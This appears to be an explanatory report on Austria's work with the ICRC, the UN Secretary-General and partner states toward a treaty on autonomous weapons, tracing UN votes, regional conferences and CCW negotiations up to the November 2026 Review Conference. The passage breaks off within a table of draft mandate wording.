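# Austria's partners in the push for a treaty on autonomous weapons

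## What does Austria want on autonomous weapons, and why does it need partners?

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Several countries already develop and use such weapons, but no treaty specifically covers them. Austria's Foreign Ministry has led the push at the United Nations for a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that binds the states that join it. The ministry works with a group of states from several regions and with the UN Secretary-General. It also works with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian body with a recognised role in promoting the laws of war, and with Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of civil society organisations that campaigns for a treaty.

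### What Austria would ban and what it would regulate

The definition above follows the one in Austria's 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. The important word is "selects". A drone that a soldier flies by remote control falls outside the definition, because the soldier selects the target before pulling the trigger. The definition would cover the same drone if it lost its radio link and its software then found and attacked a vehicle. The usual term in UN documents is "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Austria would drop "lethal", because the law of armed conflict protects civilians from injury as well as death.

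Austria favours a two-tier approach that would ban some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the rest. The ban would cover weapons whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control, and weapons that select and attack people in a manner that violates human dignity or the principles of humanity. Suppose an army releases a drone over a town to look for men with rifles and kill whomever its image-recognition software picks out. The ban would very probably cover that drone, because the software may mistake a farmer's hoe for a rifle and nobody can say beforehand who will die.

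A ship's defensive gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles would belong in the regulated category. Missiles arrive too fast for a sailor to approve each shot, but the crew knows what the gun shoots at and decides when to switch it on. Austria asks for "meaningful human control" over such weapons, which it says requires the people in charge to understand how the weapon functions and assess the place where they mean to use it. Depending on what they find, they may also have to limit its running time, area of operation, number of shots and types of target. The ship's captain might switch the gun on only during an alert and restrict it to objects within a few kilometres that fly at missile speed.

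Austria would ban attacks on people "in a manner" that violates their dignity, which leaves open whether a machine could ever select a person as a target in an acceptable manner. Negotiators of any treaty would have to settle that question.

Austria holds that existing international law applies in full to autonomous weapons but does not settle all the problems they raise. It also wants human rights law and international criminal law to be considered, because its concerns extend beyond the battlefield. Police forces and armed groups could get hold of these weapons, much of the technology has civilian uses, and private companies do a large part of the design.

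### How Austria came to lead

Austria took part in the UN's Geneva talks on autonomous weapons from their start in 2014. In April 2018 it joined the states calling for a ban. That August, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the talks turn into negotiations on a binding instrument to keep meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapons. The proposal needed everyone's agreement and did not get it.

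Two officials did much of the work that followed. One was Alexander Schallenberg, who promoted the issue as foreign minister, a post he held from 2019 to 2025 apart from two months as chancellor. In April 2024 he opened a conference in Vienna with over 1,000 participants, including delegates from 144 states. He called it this generation's "Oppenheimer moment", after the physicist who led the building of the atomic bomb and later argued for international control of it. Twelve days before the conference, the Austrian parliament had adopted an all-party motion urging the government to keep working for a treaty. The policy continued after Schallenberg left office in 2025, so the motion was probably more than symbolic.

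The other official is Alexander Kmentt, who ran the ministry's disarmament department and is now Austria's ambassador to the UN in Geneva. He also helped design the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. States negotiated that treaty in 2017 at a conference convened by the UN General Assembly by majority vote, and no nuclear-armed state took part or has joined since. This history affects how diplomats on both sides of the autonomous weapons debate interpret Austria's moves in the Assembly.

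In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the President of the ICRC called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026, and Austria adopted that deadline.

### One forum with a veto, one without force

Two UN forums deal with autonomous weapons, and each lacks what the other has.

The older venue is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts particular weapons through added protocols, such as a 1995 protocol banning lasers designed to blind. For a new protocol, a Group of Governmental Experts first discusses the weapon and drafts possible elements of an instrument. The parties then decide whether to open negotiations, either at their annual meeting or at a Review Conference, which meets periodically and takes the larger decisions. If they do, they negotiate and adopt a text, and each state then chooses whether to join. The parties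 act by consensus at every step before that choice, so a single party can stop the process at any of them.

The consensus rule also applies to the group of experts, which the parties told in 2023 to formulate elements of an instrument "by consensus" and "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The second phrase means that the elements could end up in a treaty or in something weaker, such as a political declaration. The Netherlands, which chairs the group, has drafted them since 2024 in a "rolling text", which it revises each session. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 states that agreed. On 5 September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen,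 announced that all 128 parties had reached consensus in the group, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

Agreement on the experts' text did not commit anyone to negotiate a treaty from it. At the Review Conference that November, Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, and delegates never formally adopted an agenda, a former UN nuclear official told Deen (2026) in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. The conference extended the talks for two years without committing states to a treaty. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the softened outcome to Russia's opposition.

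In the General Assembly, by contrast, each of the 193 UN members has one vote and none has a veto. A state writes a draft resolution, gathers co-sponsors and submits the draft to the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, which votes in the autumn. The full Assembly, or plenary, usually votes again in December. The resolution doesn't bind any state, so even if one on autonomous weapons passed with 190 votes, a country that builds them would have no new legal duty. But the Assembly can order reports, call meetings and convene a treaty conference, as it did for nuclear weapons. The resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

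This is why Austria cannot do much alone. It could block a decision in the CCW as easily as Russia can, but a veto would not help it get a treaty. It has no large arsenal to bargain with. It can make obstruction more awkward, but for that it needs many other states that visibly want the same thing, and experts who can say with authority what existing law fails to cover and what human control means in technical terms. Austria relies on the ICRC for the legal expertise, and says explicitly that its view of existing law follows the ICRC's. It also benefits from a campaign with members in dozens of countries, because governments can easily ignore a vote in New York if nobody at home has heard of it.

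### The Assembly texts

Austria began in the Assembly with a joint statement in October 2022, which 70 states supported. A joint statement needs no vote and commits its signatories to little, so it was an easy way to find out how many states would support Austria's effort. A resolution followed in each of the next three years.

| Text | What the states asked for | First Committee vote (for–against–abstaining) | Plenary vote (for–against–abstaining) |
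|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement, 2022 | No request to a UN body; 70 states declared a common concern | None | None |
| Resolution 78/241, 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views, and a place on the next year's agenda | 164–5–8 (1 November) | 152–4–11 (22 December) |
| Resolution 79/62, 2024 | Two days of informal consultations in New York in 2025, open to all states | 161–3–13 (5 November) | 166–3–15 (2 December) |
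| Resolution 80/57, 2025 | That CCW parties work towards completing the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations" | 156–5–8 (6 November) | 164–6–7 (1 December) |

The committee counts come from Stop Killer Robots' reports *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The campaign's headline figure for 2026 is 163 states in favour. Its earlier headline figures were all First Committee votes, so this one most likely is too and should be compared with the 156 from 2025.

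The share of voting states in favour in the committee stayed almost the same between 2023 and 2025. The number of votes in favour fell from 164 to 156, but eight fewer states voted in 2025. Across all six votes in the table, between 90 and 93 per cent of the states that voted were in favour.

The resolutions these states voted for are modest. In 2023 the states asked for a report, and in 2024 for two days of talks. Even the 2025 resolution, the most pointed of the three, mentions negotiations only as a future step and leaves them to the CCW, where any state can veto a decision. A state could vote for all three and still oppose a treaty, so the majorities show broad concern about the weapons but are weaker evidence of how many states would sign binding rules.

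The states that voted no or abstained matter more than their number suggests. In the 2023 plenary, Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted no, and China, Iran, Israel and Türkiye were among those that abstained (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Human Rights Watch noted that India and the four abstainers named here had been investing heavily in military AI for use in autonomous weapons. A year later, Russia and Belarus voted no again, North Korea switched from abstaining to voting no, and India abstained. Human Rights Watch's report on that vote (2024) also lists Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states as new abstainers. Ukraine is at war with Russia and the others are near it, and they may well fear rules that would bind them but not Russia. The United States neither voted no nor abstained in either year, according to these lists, yet by November 2026 Deen named it with Russia as the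 main source of resistance to a treaty.

### Does the Assembly undermine the CCW?

Russia objected to the Assembly route from the first resolution. Its representative told the First Committee on 1 November 2023, in explaining Russia's vote, that the text "seeks to undermine" what states had created under the CCW, according to the UN meeting coverage in the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023).

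There is a serious argument for keeping the talks on autonomous weapons in the CCW alone. Military powers take part there, alongside states that will never build such weapons, because nobody can outvote them. If the majority can take any dispute to the UN General Assembly in New York, where it always wins, the powers have less reason to compromise in Geneva. Two forums may also produce two sets of terms, and small delegations have to staff both.

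The resolutions give little support to the charge that their sponsors want to replace the CCW. The 2024 consultations were to take place "in full complementarity with" the expert group's mandate, and Stop Killer Robots, which wanted a stronger text, remarked that the sponsors had taken care to support the group. The 2025 draft, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), welcomes the rolling text and encourages more states to join the CCW.

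Russia's complaint is stronger if it is about pressure. In an April 2026 speech to the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security forum centred on Southeast Asia, Kmentt said openly that the resolutions had set out clear expectations of the expert group, and that a strong and united call could give it the push it needed to move to the next phase (Kmentt 2026, *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*). A state that relies on its veto would see such pressure as interference, even if it is politely worded.

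Kmentt's main argument for the Assembly is that many countries are missing from the talks in Geneva. The CCW has 128 parties, which leaves out about a third of the UN's members, and Kmentt told the forum that the gap is especially large in the forum's own region. Some parties also cannot afford to follow the talks. Kmentt expects autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, to be fairly cheap and to spread easily, so countries that will never develop them may still face them. On this view, those countries should have a say in the rules, and the Assembly gives them one.

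The other half of the case concerns the topics the expert group covers. The group concentrates on how to apply the law of armed conflict, so it gives little attention to arms races, accidental escalation, the spread of the weapons to armed groups, and human rights law, which would govern police use of the weapons. Kmentt argued that escalation falls plainly within the First Committee's remit.

The argument about absent states seems hard to answer as a case for discussing these weapons in the Assembly, but it is weaker as a case for making rules there. Most of the states that the Assembly adds do not build the weapons, and a treaty would not bind the builders if they stayed out. Supporters of a treaty can reply that the builders are not offering to accept binding rules in the CCW either. Kmentt did not ask the forum to choose between the Assembly and the CCW. In April 2026 Austria said it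 still hoped the CCW would negotiate from the experts' text, and Kmentt accepted that the talks had to address the concerns of the few hesitant states.

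## What do the Red Cross and the UN Secretary-General contribute?

The ICRC gives Austria's push for a treaty on autonomous weapons legal arguments and draft rules that don't come from a government with its own arsenal to protect. The UN Secretary-General can bring the subject before every UN member, including those outside the CCW. Neither can vote for a treaty or join one.

### Where their authority comes from

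In the Geneva Conventions of 1949, states gave the ICRC its mandate to protect and assist people affected by war. It also helps develop international humanitarian law, the laws of war. Its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, from March 2024, lists earlier weapons on which it helped prepare the law, including anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. The ICRC starts with a weapon's actual or foreseeable effects on people and raises its concerns with governments.

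The ICRC had asked for international limits on autonomous weapons since 2015, and in May 2021 it recommended new legally binding rules. Frank Sauer, a researcher at the University of the Federal Armed Forces in Munich, told Defense One (2021) that this was "potentially game-changing", because the ICRC's positions had greatly affected the bans on mines and blinding lasers. The ICRC's backing can help get a treaty written, but it can't make the military powers accept one. The United States, Russia and China all joined the laser ban, which states negotiated inside the CCW, but none of them joined the mine ban.

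The Secretary-General can speak out and, when the General Assembly asks, collect states' views and report on them. He cannot open treaty negotiations or make rules. Carolyne Mélanie Régimbal, who heads the Geneva branch of the UN's disarmament office, said at a UN Geneva press briefing in August 2026 that states were the main decision-makers and would settle both the content of any treaty and the timetable.

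### The appeal of October 2023

On 5 October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric asked world leaders to open negotiations on a legally binding instrument and conclude them by 2026. In the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*, they called for a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can predict and described the autonomous targeting of humans as "a moral line that we must not cross". For all other autonomous weapons, they proposed limits on where, when and for how long armies use them, on the types of target and on the scale of force. People would also have to be able to supervise the weapons and switch them off in time.

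They argued that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, but that without a specific agreement each state can decide for itself what those laws require. This is probably their most persuasive point, because it doesn't depend on forecasts about technology. They also feared that governments would go to war more readily if they expected machines to keep their own soldiers out of danger, and that the technology was becoming easier to obtain.

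Guterres and Spoljaric were too sweeping when they described machine-learning algorithms as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". Engineers can train image-recognition software, then freeze and test it before putting it in a weapon. It will not rewrite itself in flight, although it may still fail in ways the testers did not foresee. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) is more careful, and singles out software that changes after activation and software whose output the user cannot explain.

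Guterres had already proposed the 2026 deadline in *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy brief of July 2023. The deadline was very ambitious. Later in 2023, the CCW parties gave their expert group until the 2026 Review Conference just to formulate elements of an instrument, so this preparatory work would end in the same year as the appeal's deadline for a finished treaty.

The appeal came just under four weeks before the First Committee voted on Austria's first resolution, on 1 November 2023. The timing suited Austria, but it proves little, since the First Committee meets every October and anyone who wanted to influence it would publish around then. The texts that Austria, the ICRC and the Secretary-General published contain no evidence of coordination. The appeal does not mention Austria or its draft, and Austria endorsed the appeal in its submission the following year without claiming any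 part in it. The ICRC later wrote that the vote "mirrored" the joint call, which describes a resemblance rather than a plan. The resemblance was only partial, because the resolution requested a report and the appeal was for a treaty.

### What changed in August 2026

Guterres and Spoljaric renewed the appeal on 25 August 2026, in a statement that the ICRC published. In 2023 they had written that it was "not too late" to act. This time they wrote that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" and that negotiations "must begin now". They set no new date for finishing the negotiations.

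In their second appeal, they also chose a forum. In the first, they had mentioned the Human Rights Council, the CCW and the General Assembly without preferring any. They now called the CCW's Review Conference that November "the clearest path available" and the experts' work of the past three years the "ideal basis" for negotiations. This choice aligned the appeal with Austria's 2025 resolution but also tied the appeal to the CCW's consensus rule.

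The new text describes the rules in less detail, asking only for "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) noted that it did not call for a blanket ban. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, gave more detail at the press briefing that day. He said the ICRC wanted to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

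Gisel also told reporters that there was no confirmed evidence that anyone had used fully autonomous weapons to target human beings, though he saw developments heading that way. The warning about a red line was therefore a judgement about a trend. Guterres and Spoljaric presumably meant only newer weapons that search for people with sensors and software, since the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons also includes mines, and anti-personnel mines have killed people without a human decision for generations.

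### The ICRC's rules beside Austria's

The ICRC bases its rules on a problem commanders face before activating an autonomous weapon. Someone who fires an ordinary missile at a chosen target has to judge whether that one strike is lawful. The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know which target it will hit, or exactly when and where, so they have to judge every strike it could make, throughout the area and for the whole time it is active.

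Suppose a drone circles over 20 kilometres of road for six hours and attacks anything shaped like a tank. The commander would have to foresee every bus that might pull up beside a tank and every crew that might surrender. If the drone flew for ten minutes over one empty field, the commander could foresee what might happen. Most of the ICRC's restrictions work by reducing the number of things that could happen.

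The table compares the ICRC's draft rules with Austria's submission to the Secretary-General from the same year. Austria refers readers to its Geneva working papers for further detail, so some points may be missing from its side only because the submission is short.

| Point | ICRC, March 2024 | Austria, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | Ban, if users cannot understand and predict what will trigger the weapon, or cannot predict and limit its effects | Ban, if people cannot adequately explain, predict or control the effects |
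| Weapons that target people | Ban on all of them | Ban on those that select and attack people in a manner that violates human dignity, humanity or public conscience |
| Permitted targets | Only objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars | Limits on types of target where the situation requires them |
| Time, area and number of attacks | Limits in all cases | Limits where an assessment of the weapon and its surroundings calls for them |
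| Switching the weapon off | Users must be able to, as far as feasible; otherwise the weapon must destroy or disable itself | No specific rule |
| Human control | The principle behind the rules, even if the treaty does not use the phrase | The explicit standard for every weapon outside the bans |
| Software and data | Possible requirements for testing and training | Rules on data quality, bias and cyber security, with new checks after changes |
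| Monitoring | Useful, but must not delay the bans | Regular international review |

The ICRC and the Secretary-General agree on the two-tier approach and on unpredictable weapons, but the ICRC would restrict the remaining weapons more tightly. Under its rule on targets, an army could let an autonomous weapon attack a warship but not a civilian lorry carrying ammunition. The lorry is a military target only while soldiers use it, and a sensor may not detect the difference. The ICRC's wording on civilians has varied. In 2021 and 2026 it wanted to confine these weapons to places without civilians, while the 2024 draft requires users to avoid "concentrations of civilians".

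Austria does not back the ICRC's full ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC's practical reason for the ban is that a soldier can surrender or fall wounded in the seconds before a strike, which would make the attack unlawful. It also holds that killing people through a machine process undermines their dignity. Austria's wording leaves room for exceptions, so a government could accept it and still build a weapon that seeks out and attacks soldiers in a trench.

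Austria's submission does not explain the qualification. It may be meant to keep the support of more states, because the full ban seems to have less support than the two-tier approach. In his 2024 summary of states' views, Guterres wrote that "many" states supported the two-tier approach but only "several" called for a ban on weapons designed to target humans directly. He himself repeated that machines must not target humans, but the treaty he asked for would ban weapons that function without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war. Read literally, that ban would cover only weapons that meet both conditions.

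### How the three work together

Spoljaric joined Schallenberg on the opening panel of Austria's Vienna conference in April 2024, according to the programme in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In *Statement by ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric to the Vienna Conference* (2024), she thanked him by name, repeated the 2026 date and called for both of the ICRC's bans. In the submission it wrote after the conference, Austria kept its own narrower wording on people.

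She also addressed the objection that countries that build these weapons would not join a treaty. She said states had adopted seven new treaties on the laws of war in three decades, and that these had influenced governments and arms makers even in countries that had not ratified them. Withdrawals from such treaties have since weakened the argument. Austria told the UN in 2026 that it had held talks at home about withdrawals from the mine ban and the cluster munitions ban. Poland and the three Baltic states, which abstained on Austria's 2024 resolution, were among those that left the mine ban.

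In October 2024 Austria raised autonomous weapons at the 34th International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which brings together the states party to the Geneva Conventions and the national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies every four years. Austria made a pledge there, *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, that other states and national societies could also sign. Signatories promise to work "with urgency" for an international legal instrument. The pledge doesn't mention a ban on targeting people. It measures progress by the meetings signatories attend or organise and the initiatives they support, so a government could fulfil it without coming any closer to a treaty.

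In the other, more concrete pledge, the RCRC Conference's *Establishment of Strategic Consultations between Austria and the ICRC*, Austria promised to meet the ICRC every year to discuss humanitarian aid, the laws of war and humanitarian disarmament. They first met in Geneva on 24 June 2025. Austria also reported giving the ICRC €36.4 million between 2024 and 2026 for people affected by armed conflict, not for work on weapons law.

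Guterres's staff wrote to governments on 1 February 2024 to prepare the report that Austria's first resolution had requested. The report, a UN General Assembly document dated 1 July, came out that August. Human Rights Watch (2024) counted 58 submissions from more than 73 countries and 33 from the ICRC and civil society groups. The report contains fewer, with 46 from states and groups of states and 29 from others. The higher figures probably include replies that arrived after the 25 May cut-off. The UN promised to put those replies on its website.

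Both supporters and opponents of a treaty replied, including China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States. States broadly agreed that international law applies to these weapons, and many stressed human control over the use of force. Supporters of a treaty wanted to clarify existing law and fill gaps in it, while others considered it sufficient. The report also records the view that autonomous weapons could protect civilians better, through greater precision and fewer errors by tired or frightened soldiers.

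*Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (Klare and Liang, 2024) reports Stop Killer Robots' finding that 47 of the 58 submissions supported some form of prohibition or regulation. That figure shows the balance of opinion more clearly than the official summary, which mostly attributes views to "several" states without counting them.

Guterres repeated the call for a treaty by 2026 in his conclusions. He also suggested that states could hold informal consultations on the report, and Austria's next resolution set them up. On 12 and 13 May 2025, 96 states met in New York, and Guterres and Spoljaric opened the meeting with recorded statements, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need for all states*. In *Preserving human control over the use of force*, Spoljaric (2025) called the experts' rolling text "a sound basis for negotiations".

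Delegates spent much of the time on subjects that the Geneva talks had neglected. Austria and several Latin American states asked who would answer in court for an unlawful attack if the operator could not have predicted it. Human Rights Watch (2025) counted at least two dozen participants from outside the CCW. Their attendance supports Austria's case for the Assembly, although most UN members outside the CCW apparently stayed away.

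### After the deadline

When the Review Conference extended the talks in November, states had missed the 2026 deadline without starting negotiations. AP reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, called the conference's result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass was "half full or half empty", given Guterres's hope for a binding deal that year. The result failed to meet the 2023 appeal, but it was closer to what UN officials had reason to expect after Régimbal warned in August that negotiations were unlikely to happen overnight.

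Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026. As of 4 December, the Security Council had not agreed on a successor, according to the Associated Press's *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). The General Assembly can ask the next Secretary-General for further reports, but the call for a treaty was Guterres's own policy, and a successor can drop it.

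## Which states work with Austria, and what did the regional conferences add?

Only states can negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, and Austria had partners among them before it went to the General Assembly in October 2022. Earlier that year, it joined Argentina and other states (2022) in giving the CCW's expert group a working paper. Three of the other signatories, Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, each later hosted a regional conference on these weapons, as did Trinidad and Tobago, which is not a party to the CCW.

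### Costa Rica and the Belén Communiqué

Costa Rica's government and FUNPADEM, a local non-governmental organisation, held the first of these conferences in San José on 23 and 24 February 2023. Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023) lists 29 Latin American and Caribbean countries that took part, and reports that 33 issued the final text, the Belén Communiqué. *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023), from the advocacy organisation Article 36, also counts 33, while Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* gives "over 30". The region has exactly 33 sovereign states, so if the figure of 33 is right, all of them endorsed the text, including the four missing from the list of participants (Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua, and Saint Kitts and Nevis).

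In the communiqué, the states agreed to "collaborate to promote the urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument" containing both prohibitions and regulations. They called meaningful human control "paramount" and invoked human rights law as well as the laws of war, which is close to Austria's position. They did not set a date or choose a forum for the negotiations, so voting for Austria's resolutions would be enough to keep the promise.

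A week earlier, the United States had proposed a non-binding declaration on the military use of AI, and the Netherlands had closed a conference in The Hague with a "call to action" that 57 countries endorsed, by the Dutch count. Neither initiative included a call for new law. After Belén, governments that wanted a treaty had a text of their own to cite.

Austria attended as one of 13 observer countries. Russia and the United States also observed, so attendance alone did not indicate support. The Philippine delegation, another observer, credited Costa Rica with leading global efforts and said it would accept voluntary norms only if they brought binding ones closer (Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs, *Philippine Statement for the High-Level Segment*).

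### The Caribbean, the Indo-Pacific and West Africa

Trinidad and Tobago hosted the next of the four regional conferences in September 2023, for the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), a bloc of mostly small island states. CARICOM adopted a declaration in favour of a treaty. Article 36 had hoped that other regional groups would copy the Belén model, and had welcomed the involvement of Caribbean states outside the CCW at Belén. In San José, Trinidad and Tobago, one of those states, had already welcomed the possibility of action in the General Assembly or the Human Rights Council.

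The Philippines followed in December 2023 with a meeting for the Indo-Pacific, which seems to have ended without a joint declaration. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Regional and global conferences and other initiatives related to LAWS* (2025) praises the "strong declarations" from the other three conferences but mentions none from this one. A common text would have been hard to agree on because the region includes India and China, neither of which had supported Austria's first resolution.

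Sierra Leone hosted the last conference, for the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), in April 2024. The conference communiqué also called for a legally binding instrument.

All four conferences were the hosts' own initiatives. Andreas Bilgeri (2024), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, lists them with a fifth in Luxembourg and calls Austria's Vienna conference the "culmination" of the series. He does not claim that Austria helped organise the four, though as an Austrian diplomat who worked on the 2023 resolution, he had good reason to mention any such role.

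### Vienna, April 2024

Austria gave the regional hosts prominent roles at its own conference on 29 and 30 April. The programme on Reaching Critical Will's site lists the foreign ministers of Costa Rica and Sierra Leone on the two high-level panels. Diplomats from Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone each co-moderated an expert panel with an Austrian official, and Trinidad and Tobago made a statement from the floor. More countries attended the conference than are parties to the CCW.

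The Austrian chair's summary recorded a "strong convergence" on the two-tier approach, according to *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation* (Klare, 2024). Under that approach, states would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use in accordance with international law, as well as those that are ethically unacceptable, and regulate the rest. China, Russia and the United States all spoke in Vienna, but the summary did not commit them to anything because it was the host's own account and no delegation had to agree to it. It is weaker evidence of what governments had accepted than the Belén Communiqué, which the states themselves adopted.

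The organisers acknowledged that the participants had not agreed on how to regulate the weapons. According to Klare, most of the states represented wanted to negotiate a treaty, including Austria, Brazil, Egypt, Germany and Pakistan. Most participants also seemed ready to move the discussions from the CCW to the General Assembly, but Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred to keep them in the CCW.

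### Who sponsors Austria's resolutions?

Kmentt names ten states behind the 2023 UN General Assembly resolution. The Assembly's record lists 31 sponsors for the 2025 draft, including 21 that submitted the text and ten that added their names later. Comparing these figures probably exaggerates the growth in sponsorship, because Kmentt may have named only the closest partners, while the UN counts every state that signs.

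All four regional conference hosts were among the draft's 31 sponsors. Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone sponsored it from the start, and Trinidad and Tobago joined later. Only 12 of the 33 Latin American and Caribbean states sponsored the draft. The only CARICOM sponsors were Barbados and Trinidad and Tobago, and the only West African sponsors were Cabo Verde and Sierra Leone.

These figures suggest that the regional declarations produced few new active partners. Three of the four hosts had already been working with Austria since at least 2022. The figures don't show that support fell after the conferences, because a government can vote for a resolution without sponsoring it. The conferences mainly put whole regions on record in favour of a treaty, including countries that have no vote in Geneva.

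### From 42 states to 76

Brazil, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland drafted the September 2025 statement in favour of negotiating from the rolling text, according to Brazil's working paper for the CCW (2025). Austria joined the statement, which gathered more support than any other initiative inside the CCW. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists 39 CCW parties and three observer states. The list includes ten of the twelve treaty supporters that Klare named in Vienna, all except Egypt and South Africa. It also includes Italy, from the group that had preferred the CCW. The two camps could agree on this statement because it supported negotiations but kept them in the CCW.

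Costa Rica and Sierra Leone also joined, but the Philippines and Trinidad and Tobago did not. States outside the CCW could join too, and Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand did so as observers.

In November, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) resubmitted the statement on behalf of 44 states. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria were new, and Malawi and Samoa no longer appeared. WILPF (2026), the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, reported that support rose from over 40 states to over 70 within the week of the expert group's March 2026 session, after a group of African states joined the call. By September, Automated Decision Research counted 76 states, including 70 of the 128 CCW parties, a majority.

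The African states raised the number of supporters in the CCW more than any of the regional conferences visibly had. Sierra Leone's conference may have prepared some of them to act, but the African Group covers the whole continent and acted almost two years later.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

These 76 states had backed versions of the text that were under discussion before the expert group's last session. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia, the United States and others insisted during that session on changes to provisions that had wide support.

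The report the group adopted on 5 September still describes what a lethal autonomous weapons system is. It affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and contains restrictions on systems that cannot comply. But delegates removed references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. They also narrowed the legal basis from international law as a whole to the laws of war.

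These cuts were a setback for Austria because its two proposed bans rest on predictability and human dignity, and it also wants human rights law to apply. Human Rights Watch still considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiations. A treaty conference could in principle restore the missing parts, but it would need the consent of the governments that had just removed them.

### The proposal of the seven

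In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed that the Review Conference open negotiations on a new CCW protocol. Løvold (2026) describes the plan in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. An expert group open to all CCW parties would negotiate for 25 days in 2027, over three sessions in Geneva, and submit a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. The seven left the bans and restrictions to the negotiators, who would start from the elements agreed in September.

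None of the four regional hosts was among the seven. Trinidad and Tobago is not a CCW party and would have had no say in the decision, which would explain its absence. The Philippines, Costa Rica and Sierra Leone are parties, but opposition to a treaty is an unlikely reason for their absence. Costa Rica and Sierra Leone had already called for negotiations through Brazil's statement, and the Philippines had sponsored Austria's resolution a year earlier.

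The division of labour in Geneva may be a better explanation. Automated Decision Research counted interventions at the expert group's March session. Austria and Brazil each made at least ten, Ireland, Mexico and Panama each made at least five, and none of the regional hosts reached five. So most of the seven already had diplomats debating the text line by line. A host that wins over its neighbours at a conference may not have the staff in Geneva for that work.

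Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the committee handling the issue at the Review Conference, proposed a second timetable. On 23 October he released a draft mandate with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by 2028, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Like the seven, Schialer wanted a protocol, but his plan gave negotiators five more days of talks and an extra year to finish.

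Russia and the United States wanted neither version, preferring open-ended discussions to negotiations and voluntary guidelines to a protocol. On 29 October, only they, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against that year's Assembly resolution in the First Committee.

### The Review Conference

Russia held up the opening of the talks on Monday 16 November with an old dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). A year earlier, Australia (2025) had submitted a protest on behalf of some fifty states, including Austria, about the treatment of observers.

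Once talks on the mandate began, a clear majority supported a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted a one-year deadline. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces what happened to the text after that. Løvold publishes with Lex International, a group that advocates for international law, and the talks were closed to the public, so his account probably relies on delegates who wanted a treaty.

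| Time | Wording under discussion | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A treaty is the stated goal |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Both key terms are in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law | New rules only "where appropriate" |
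| Friday night | First a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts, presumed to be a protocol, then the same without the presumption | A treaty becomes one possible result |
| Around 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Legal force left open |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No negotiations, and no mention of prohibitions |

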